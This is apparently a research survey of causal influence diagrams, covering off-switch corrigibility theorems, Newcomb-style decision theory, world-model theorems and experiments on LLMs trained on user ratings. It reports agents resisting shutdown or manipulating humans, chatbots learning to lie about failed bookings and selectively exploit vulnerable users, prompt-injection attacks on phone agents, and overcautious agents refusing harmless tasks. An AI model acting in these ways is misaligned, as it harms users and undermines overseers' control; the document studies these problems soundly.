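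A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the human's utility function that preserves vigilance. Both properties are necessary because the new utility function could include a huge penalty for disobedience or for failing to ensure vigilance. However rare the failure is, a large enough penalty makes the policy worse than shutting down. Obedience therefore has to cover even requests that the human would never normally make.

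### Objectives that might produce control

Utility indifference compensates the agent for the reward it loses when somebody asks it to shut down. The agent then makes its first decision as if no request could come, so it may create helpers that won't stop. Causal indifference avoids this by choosing the policy that maximises

$$E[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + E[R^S \mid do(H=0)]$$

where $R^N$ rewards the normal task and $R^S$ rewards shutting down. The agent prepares for both requests and gains nothing by changing which one it gets. But it may still manipulate the human as a side effect. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulation raises the agent's reward even with the request held fixed. Under both methods, the agent manipulates the human, whose expected utility falls to −0.25.

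Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead makes the agent maximise the human's utility while learning what that utility is. This can fail if the agent starts with wrong beliefs about the human. In another counterexample, the agent manipulates the human for a small gain, then corrects for the distortion it expects in their answer. If the actual distortion differs from what it expected, the human's utility is −2/3, whereas it would have been 2/3 if the agent had asked honestly and followed the answer.

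Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works by definition if any policy meets these constraints. However, checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's utility function, and a designer who knew it could have the agent maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan to keep the human informed, or penalising irreversible effects to encourage caution. They expect some of these to fall short, since the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

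### Objections and later theorems

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) objects to requiring an explicit human utility function. Nayebi's agent has five objectives in strict priority order: wait for the human's answer, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. In a one-round game, every optimal policy waits and leaves the switch working. If the learned objectives are off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ and the agent's planning by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, the probability of a violation is at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$ for a constant $C$.

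Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction and still leave the human worse off, or benefit the human without accepting correction. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's result. This only partly answers the objection, because the agent no longer needs the human's utility function to defer, but the guarantee of benefit still depends on that function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has a similar gap. It turns any goal into one that makes the agent accept shutdown, but whether the agent keeps the human informed and makes shutdown harmless depends on the original goal.

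Another objection is that the models exaggerate how much agents would resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects when nobody does. Thorstad points out that nobody in this model asks the agent to stop. A request would be evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also mind disobeying.

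Carey and Everitt's model already includes the request, but it doesn't assume that the agent cares what the request means. Thorstad's reply requires an agent that does care and is also unsure of its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, however, that agents will by default treat their goals as settled. Even an agent that shares the human's payoffs may not defer reliably. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either side more information can make the agent defer less, even though the human is rational and can answer without penalty.

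Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that training didn't cover. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. If the agent is patient enough, each function that favours shutdown then has counterparts that favour staying on, so shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This undermines the assumption that the functions are equally likely, but it doesn't guarantee that obedience will generalise.

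Preventing resistance can also limit what an agent achieves. One proposal trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The trained agent presses it only half the time, no matter how much more it could achieve in five steps.

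## What if the choice was predicted, or shares a cause with the outcome?

Pearl holds that people should not treat an act they are still considering as evidence about its causes. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s. Pearl's view matches causal decision theory, in which an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest $E[U \mid do(A=a)]$. In evidential decision theory, the agent picks the action with the highest $E[U \mid A=a]$, as if it had just learned that it was doing $a$. In both theories, the agent also conditions on what it has observed.

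Suppose a hidden state $S$ influences both the act and the utility, as severity did in the hospital example. The evidential agent weights the possible states by $P(s \mid a)$ and the causal agent weights them by $P(s)$, so they can disagree only if the act carries information about $S$. The evidential formula also needs a probability for each act. Causal influence diagrams don't include one, so the graphs below are ordinary causal graphs, in which the act has a probability like any other variable.

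### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether they have the lesion must decide whether to smoke. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead uses a story about a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet cats, because real smoking does cause cancer. The paper's numbers can also be applied to the lesion problem. Half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke. Smoking has a utility of 1, and every carrier gets an illness with a utility of −10.

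Among smokers, 80% are carriers, and among non-smokers, 20% are. Conditioning on the act gives

$$E[U \mid \text{smoke}] = 0.8 \times (-9) + 0.2 \times 1 = -7 \qquad E[U \mid \text{abstain}] = 0.2 \times (-10) = -2$$

Under do(), half of the population carry the lesion whether or not they smoke, so smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5. The causal agent smokes, while the evidential agent abstains. Abstaining seems wrong, since it gives up a pleasure without making the lesion less likely. The doctor made the same mistake by withholding a useful treatment because treated patients tend to be severe cases.

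### Newcomb's problem

Evidential reasoning looks better in a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Conditioning on the choice gives

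$$E[U \mid \text{one box}] = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$E[U \mid \text{two boxes}] = 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the opaque box is full. Under do(), taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$. The choice can't change what is already in the box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

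Evidential agents usually leave with a million, and causal agents hardly ever do. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have got nothing by taking it alone. An evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

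Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility the agent gets. By that standard, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and should pet the cat (or smoke) in the other problem. Neither theory leads to both choices.

### Setting the act or setting the rule

The predictor must have learned something about the agent that also explains the agent's choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, take this to be the agent's decision rule, which has its own node, $\tilde A$, in a mechanised graph. With $P$ for the prediction and $\tilde P$ for the rule that produces it, the arrows are

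$$\tilde A \to A \to U \qquad \tilde A \to \tilde P \to P \to U$$

An agent can now evaluate a choice in three ways.

| Operation | Effect on the prediction | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on $A$ | the act is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| do($A$) | none, because the arrow from $\tilde A$ to $A$ disappears | $1{,}000{,}000q$ | $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$ |
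| do($\tilde A$) | the new rule changes both the act and the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Both interventions correspond to possible experiments. To measure the effect of do($A$), an experimenter would randomly assign people to take one box or both, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. To measure the effect of do($\tilde A$), she would randomly assign people a rule before the predictor studied them. Taking both boxes would earn $1,000 more on average than taking one in the first experiment, and $979,000 less in the second. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on both results, but they disagree about which experiment resembles an agent making up its mind.

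Whether training produces an agent that one-boxes depends on when the predictor examines the agent's policy. If she examines each trained policy before filling the boxes, a training process that keeps the highest-earning policies will favour one-boxing. The ordinary graph has no path from the act to the prediction, so it admits no instrumental control incentive on the prediction. But this graphical test is unreliable here, because the predictor's rule for filling the boxes depends on the agent's policy.

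MacDermott and colleagues use two more problems to distinguish the theories further. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the box full. An agent that sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whether it conditions on its act or intervenes on it. But such agents average $11,000, since they usually find the box empty. Agents that follow the rule "leave the thousand if the million is there" average $990,010. To arrive at this rule, an agent must compare whole rules without conditioning on what it sees. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless.

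The predictor in this problem must respond to the agent's decision rule rather than to its act. Otherwise an agent could make every prediction false by taking only the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full.

In the other problem, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that runs the same source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Physically changing one player's rule doesn't change the copy's rule, so even an agent that intervenes on its rule defects. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that agents should instead intervene on a logical fact, the output of their decision function. Since the copy runs the same function, this approach treats the copy's choice as something the agent sets along with its own.

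| What the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E[U \mid A, \text{observations}]$ (evidential) | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| $E[U \mid do(A), \text{observations}]$ (causal) | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| $E[U \mid \tilde A]$ (updateless evidential) | one box | one box | cooperate |
| $E[U \mid do(\tilde A)]$, physical causation (updateless causal) | one box | one box | defect |
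| $E[U \mid do(\tilde A)]$, logical causation (functional) | one box | one box | cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues see a serious gap in the functional theory. A randomised trial can show what follows from a physical intervention, but nobody knows how to find out, even in principle, what would follow from a logical one. They suggest using the updateless evidential theory instead, because it needs only observed frequencies and seems to differ from the functional theory only in problems that may not be well defined.

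### Is deciding a kind of intervention?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of this dispute is misplaced. In their view, both camps can maximise conditional expected utility, but they disagree about whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern reconstructs the argument that an agent that regards its choice as an intervention gets the causal answer from the evidential formula. If the graph includes a variable $I$ that has no causes and sets the value of $A$, then every path from $I$ to the hidden state $S$ contains a collider, so $I$ and $S$ are independent. The evidential expectation $E[U \mid I=a]$ therefore equals the causal one, $E[U \mid do(A=a)]$.

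An agent facing Newcomb's predictor has little reason to think it is intervening, because the predictor has been right about nearly everyone else, and they deliberated too. Stern suggests a two-boxer could respond that rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the model causes it. On this view, the agent should decide as if its choice were genuine, even if it is almost certain that it isn't. This response makes the recommendation to two-box consistent, but it ignores the case the agent thinks most likely.

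Stern also finds two gaps in the argument, one of which concerns knowledge of the future. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, which could result from her smoking or from a much more dangerous genetic condition. If she decides to smoke, the genetic condition becomes less likely given what the oracle said, because birth weight is a collider. Maximising conditional expected utility can therefore favour smoking, even if she dislikes it and it can't change the baby's genes. Influence diagrams exclude such cases. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), extends Meek and Glymour's approach to crystal balls and time travellers. *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of causal decision theory that, according to the paper, faces no new threat from such knowledge.

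The other gap is that causally unrelated events can be evidence for each other. Suppose one of two forecasters is right, and you don't know which. One gives a probability of 0.8 both to rain in New Orleans and to bad air in Shanghai, and the other gives 0.4 to both. Your probability for bad air starts at 0.6. If you learn that it rained in New Orleans, your probability that the first forecaster is right rises to 2/3, and your probability for bad air rises to 0.67. An agent's intervention could likewise be evidence about something it doesn't affect.

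Stern avoids this problem by requiring that every option have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice. If all the hypotheses the agent considers give an option the same chance, choosing it can't favour one hypothesis over another. The condition is demanding, because people come to decisions with habits and temperaments, and Stern doesn't claim to have shown that real choices meet it.

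### Motives the agent already knows

Evidential theorists have another way to reach the causal answer. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and someone deciding whether to smoke can feel the craving. Suppose that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers have the craving, and that the lesion has no other influence on smoking. Then a person with the craving has a 0.8 probability of having the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth −7 to them and abstaining −8. For a person without the craving, smoking is worth −1 and abstaining −2. So the evidential agent smokes either way.

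Philosophers call this the tickle defence, which Huttegger traces to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. In d-separation terms, conditioning on the craving blocks the path from the lesion to the act. An agent that knows its inclination can use that inclination as evidence instead of its final act, as the successful casino player did.

The tickle defence also works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies only on inclinations that the agent can notice. Stern points out that it fails if the predictor also foresees whether the agent will follow its inclination. Huttegger models deliberation as a process in which beliefs and inclinations change over time. Others had used such models against the tickle defence, but Huttegger argues that on an adequate account of deliberation the correlation between act and state can disappear. The defence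 therefore depends on how well agents know themselves, which may vary between agents.

### A causal theorist who takes one box

Eells drew a graph in which some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision causes the act. An agent that knows its own decision learns nothing more about the factor from its act, so it should take both boxes. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, proposes a simpler graph in which the decision itself is the common cause:

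$$\text{prediction} \leftarrow \text{decision} \to \text{act}$$

Deciding to take one box then makes the million more likely, and all the causation runs forward in time. Spohn concludes that a causal theorist should take one box.

The idea is easier to accept in a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink the toxin, so it seems impossible to intend at midnight to drink it. Spohn replies that having decided to do something includes refusing to reconsider it. Since the decision both earns the money and causes the drinking, you should decide at midnight to drink the toxin, and then drink it at noon.

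Spohn distinguishes this from the smoking lesion. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, a person with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire and wouldn't smoke.

In Newcomb's problem, Spohn's account requires the decision to come before the prediction, but in the usual story the agent starts deliberating only in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational agent has been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, and admits that this may be the weak part of the account. The account doesn't help an agent that is still undecided once the boxes are full. Like intervening on the rule, it shows the advantage of being a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction.

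### Can agents assign probabilities to their own acts?

In 1977 Spohn argued that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended the same principle with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Without such probabilities, the agent has no joint distribution in which to condition on the act, as in Dawid's treatment of the aspirin. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that agents give every act a positive probability in every hidden state, because an agent can't condition on something it considers impossible.

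Spohn's later paper weakens the principle. People can predict that they will brush their teeth tonight, and they can use what they know about their own reasoning to predict their choices as they would anyone else's. Choosing a strategy for later decisions also commits an agent to probabilities for later acts. These examples show that agents can assign probabilities to their future acts, but the evidential formula needs probabilities for the act they are now considering. The examples don't settle whether agents can use those probabilities in making the decision.

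### Several decisions in a row

An evidential agent that acts repeatedly must choose how much of its own future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define two evidential theories, one in which the agent conditions only on its next action and one in which it conditions on its whole policy. Causal decision theory extends to repeated action in only one way, because future interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state. Setting the whole policy therefore gives the same prediction for the next observation as setting only the next action. The causal agent still treats its past actions as evidence, unlike an agent that follows the Bayesian control rule.

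In their example, half of all people carry the parasite. A doctor can remove it, but the visit lowers utility by 4. Among people who don't see the doctor, 80% of the infected fall ill at once, which lowers their utility by 10. The rest of the infected and all the healthy meet a kitten, which 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy will pet. The infected people who met the kitten then fall ill too. Petting the kitten adds 1 to utility, but an evidential agent avoids it because it is a sign of infection.

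An agent that conditions only on its next action learns nothing about the parasite from skipping the doctor. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.4. If it meets the kitten and doesn't pet it, it is infected with probability 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

$$0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times \left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right) \approx -4.3$$

and the agent prefers to pay 4. An agent that conditions on the policy "skip the doctor and don't pet" already counts its future restraint as good news. Its probability of falling ill at once drops to 10/31, skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, and it stays at home.

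The figure of −3.5 depends on how the model treats people who fall ill immediately. They still make a second choice, though nothing is at stake, and the calculation excludes the half whose choice doesn't match the policy. Without this second choice, the value would be −5.1 and both agents would see the doctor. Adding a node for the agent's rule produces the intended disagreement more clearly. If 20% of people with the rule "don't pet" are infected, whether or not they ever meet a kitten, then skipping the doctor is worth −2 to an agent that conditions on its rule.

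Evidential agents may also refuse free information. Suppose the agent can look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Once it knows the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it will take both boxes. It values looking first and taking both at $501,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one box without looking. In the diagrams with one agent, a free observation never did harm because the agent could ignore it, but here the agent knows that it would not ignore what it saw.

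A causal agent that can act before the prediction will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. It then takes one box and ends up with $700,000, whereas it values refusing the contract and taking both boxes at $501,000. Both evidential agents refuse the contract because they expect to take one box anyway.

### Choosing a theory for a whole population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Sjölander objects that philosophers often call one theory better than another without defining a measure of performance. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can make everybody follow a decision theory $d$, for example through education, and measures performance by $E[U(d)]$, the average utility that would result. In the structural model, one variable represents a person's decision theory and another represents their beliefs, and each person corresponds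 to one setting of all the noise terms.

Sjölander adds a third option, personal decision theory. Causal agents pick the act that is best on average for the population, while personal agents pick the act they believe is best for themselves. Suppose 60% of people would be happy only if they smoked and 40% only if they didn't. If everybody follows causal decision theory, everybody smokes and 60% are happy, whereas everybody is happy if they all follow personal decision theory with correct beliefs.

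Sjölander proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, and that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory, under two assumptions. The first is that people's beliefs are correct wherever their theory relies on them. The second is that a decision theory affects utility only through the act. For personal decision theory, the first assumption means that people know exactly what each act would bring them, so it is unsurprising that no other theory does better. The theorem doesn't show how personal decision theory performs when people are uncertain about their own case.

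The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect a person's decision theory. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction rises when people follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box. With $x$ in the transparent box and $z$ as the possible prize in the opaque one, causal decision theory then does better if

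$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z}$$

For prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so the policy-maker should promote evidential decision theory if switching people to it lowers the probability of a two-box prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. In some cases, a theory that tells people to randomise does better than either evidential or causal decision theory. Setting everyone's decision theory is an intervention on the rule, so a causal theorist facing boxes whose contents are already fixed can accept this result and still take both.

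## What ties the diagrams to systems that are actually trained?

The incentive theorems describe optimal policies in a graph the analyst knows. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and developers seldom have a causal graph of the setting their system will work in. The evidence that the diagrams still apply comes from theorems about what a capable agent must have learned, and from experiments in which researchers trained systems on objectives with a known flaw.

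### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it performs well after a wide range of changes to that environment. The changes are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant or the opposite value, and a mixture is a random choice among such interventions with given probabilities. For almost all models with one decision and one utility, knowing an optimal policy for every such mixture is enough to determine the causal graph over all ancestors of the utility, together with its probabilities.

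The proof looks for the point at which the agent's choice switches. Take the sprinkler and the lawn again, where the grass turns green with probability 0.3 if the sprinkler is off. An agent that can't see the lawn earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the grass is green. We tell it that somebody will switch the sprinkler off with probability $q$, and will otherwise paint the grass green. The probability of green grass is then $0.3q + (1-q) = 1 - 0.7q$, so an optimal agent predicts "green" until $q$ reaches 5/7 and "not green" after that. An observer who sees only the predictions can work backwards from the switching point $q^*$:

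$$P(\text{green} \mid do(\text{off})) = 1 - \frac{0.5}{q^*} = 0.3$$

Mixing "sprinkler on" with "paint the grass brown" gives a probability of 1 for do(on) in the same way. The two probabilities differ, so the sprinkler affects the grass. If the arrow ran from the grass to the sprinkler, both probabilities would be 0.51. In larger graphs, the proof starts with the utility's parents and works upstream one variable at a time.

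An observer can recover an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent. If the agent in the example switches at $q = 0.65$, its expected score is never more than 0.09 below the best possible, and the observer computes 0.23 instead of 0.3. In general, the error grows in proportion to the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best expected utility), as long as the regret is small. The observer may also miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret after any of these changes.

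They tested the procedure in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, and measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities depended on the regret bound. These environments are as small as the lawn example, so the simulation provides little evidence about large trained networks.

The theorem also needs several assumptions:

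- The decision affects the utility only directly and not by changing the environment. This covers classification but excludes most reinforcement learning.
- The observer knows the utility function.
- No single policy is optimal for every possible environment.
- The agent copes with interventions on every variable upstream of the utility, including those it never observes, and somebody tells it which intervention has taken place.

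Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the first assumption and extend the result to partially observed decision processes.

A blog post, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, criticises the last one because real agents have to detect changes through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so an agent that manages the harder task must also have learned the causal model. This answers the objection, but the post makes another that is harder to answer. The theorem shows that an observer who chooses the variables can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model of the world in those variables that it consults when choosing.

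### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent sees the full state, and for every goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best attainable. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

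$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if $P = 0.5$ and the agent succeeds at least half as often as an optimal one, the error is at most 0.10 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 1,001. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore encode an accurate model, even if it is unreliable.

In the proof, we give the agent either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. Suppose running a good machine wears it out half the time, as in the earlier example. We let the agent aim for either at most $k$ breakdowns in 100 runs or more than $k$. An optimal agent switches between these aims when $k$ is near 50, which reveals that the probability of a breakdown is about one half. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model. Richens and colleagues construct one policy that is optimal for all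 goals of this kind whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from it.

One experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the length of the longest goal the agent could handle with low average regret. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the full state, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough.

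Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many changes. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't reveal which one affects the other. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing this, but a causal influence diagram must include an arrow that shows it. Both theorems also take the agent's goal as given, so they support the part of the diagram that describes the world but don't determine what to put in the utility node.

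### Do systems learn to influence users?

One can test a predicted incentive by training a system on an objective that rewards the wrong thing. If a chatbot maximises its users' ratings, the diagram contains the path reply → user's beliefs or actions → rating, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on those beliefs and actions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained such a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and let it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

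| Setting | Why a harmful reply earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | users wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence | to encourage them |
| Booking a trip | users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | to claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | users who took the action had a good experience at first | to leave out the dangers |
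| Political questions | users liked agreement | to endorse even extreme views |

The booking and advice settings are the clearest cases of a control incentive, because the reply led to a good rating by causing a false belief or an action. In the other two settings, the model mainly exploited what users already wanted.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, and also in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. The highest reward required treating the two groups differently, so there was a response incentive on the user's character, and the model behaved as the diagram predicts.

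The usual safeguards worked poorly. Replacing up to 75% of the training data with standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but left open another path from the reply to a good rating, and the model learned to steer users away from booking.

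These experiments had no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Runs with up to ten turns didn't produce much more harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured exploitation by how much more harmful a model's replies to gameable users were than its replies to the others. Larger models tended to exploit users less in therapy talk (rank correlation with model size −0.84) and more in advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

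The diagrams for therapy and advice are too similar to explain the reversal, but changes to the prompts could. When the researchers told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. When they also stated each user's vulnerability openly and removed the hints in the users' writing style, the correlation came close to the one for therapy. Safety training mattered too. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all.

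The training method can reinforce only replies that the model already produces, so safety training has a lasting influence. But early behaviour predicted later behaviour poorly. Three models from one family all began therapy training with no gap between the groups, yet one of them ended up exploiting users more than the smallest models in that family.

Eshuijs and colleagues designed their settings so that harmless replies could also earn the highest ratings from gullible users. At least one optimal policy therefore treats all users well, so by the strict definition there is no response incentive on gullibility. Several models learned to exploit gullible users anyway, so training doesn't always produce a harmless policy.

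Incentives that appear only in a prompt seem to have little effect. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that stating an incentive in the prompt didn't change how much frontier models manipulated. The ranking of models also changed from task to task. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that such wording had no detectable effect on success at 60 assistant tasks in 240 runs ($p = 0.62$). The utility node in a diagram stands for what training optimised, so these results don't contradict the diagrams, but they suggest that writing a reward into a prompt is a poor way to test a predicted incentive.

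*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation of human participants in the US, the UK and India, but it doesn't test whether a training objective causes the manipulation. The MONA and path-specific experiments described earlier come closer because they removed a path from the objective and compared the trained agents.

### Giving an agent its own diagram

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have the agent itself use the diagrams. Before starting a task, a language model builds a causal influence diagram with the PyCID library, including utility nodes for both helpfulness and safety. A program checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts, then converts it to text and adds it to the agent's prompt. In that prompt, the researchers also ask the agent to consider the consequences of its next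 action. The model can update the diagram after every step.

In one task, a user asks a phone agent to forward the latest message, which contains a verification code. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt noted that it shouldn't share sensitive information and then forwarded the code. The agent whose diagram included a "privacy violation" node asked the user for consent.

Hahm and colleagues compared the method with a basic prompt and with each benchmark's own safety prompt on three benchmarks: MobileSafetyBench, with tasks on an emulated phone; RedCode-Exec, with 4,050 tests involving risky code; and AgentHarm, with 176 harmful tasks and 176 similar harmless ones. The first three columns of figures below are refusal rates on RedCode-Exec. The last two give the number of phone tasks, out of ten, in which the agent resisted malicious instructions hidden in a message or post.

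| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Diagram | Resisted, safety prompt | Resisted, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 7 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 3 | 3 |

On the phone benchmark, GPT-4o refused 80% of the risky tasks, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. On AgentHarm, the gain was 13 points. The phone result depended heavily on keeping the diagram up to date, because many of the risks appear only during the task. Without updates, GPT-4o refused just 37%.

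Even with the method, harmful code achieved its purpose in 34% to 52% of RedCode-Exec tests, depending on the model. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added wrong nodes to the diagram after reading malicious text, so an attacker can corrupt the safeguard. Agents also completed fewer harmless tasks on AgentHarm, and when operating a phone, some asked for permission before reading a text message that the user had told them to use. The method made each action cost about three times as much.

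It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the causal structure. The agent doesn't run an incentive test on its diagram, and the study doesn't compare the method with an equally long list of risks without arrows. All four models date from 2024 and are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the gains may not carry over to newer models.

### Where a graph is not enough

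All these uses require somebody to supply the right graph. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow between two chance variables can include it, because any incentive that the larger graph rules out is also absent without the arrow. This doesn't work for information links, since an extra observation can make another observation useless. A graph with too many arrows also rules out very little. Richens and Everitt's theorems suggest that an analyst could instead learn the graph from a capable agent. But in the AIhub interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli says the existing algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and nobody yet has a version that scales to practical use.

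Adding probabilities and payoffs to a graph lets us calculate how strong an incentive is, but even this may not predict what training produces. The model learned to exploit gameable users even when they were only 2% of all users and exploiting them could add little to its average rating. It could recognise these users, so exploiting them didn't lower its ratings from anybody else.

The causal structure may change while the system is running. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents such changes as interventions on a known model. The agent assigns a probability to each possible change and each possible state, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. This works for changes the modeller can describe in advance. Richens and Everitt point out that adding new variables to the environment isn't naturally an intervention, so an agent that gains access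 to a new tool may need a new diagram. Hahm and colleagues' agents can add nodes as they go, but may add the wrong ones.

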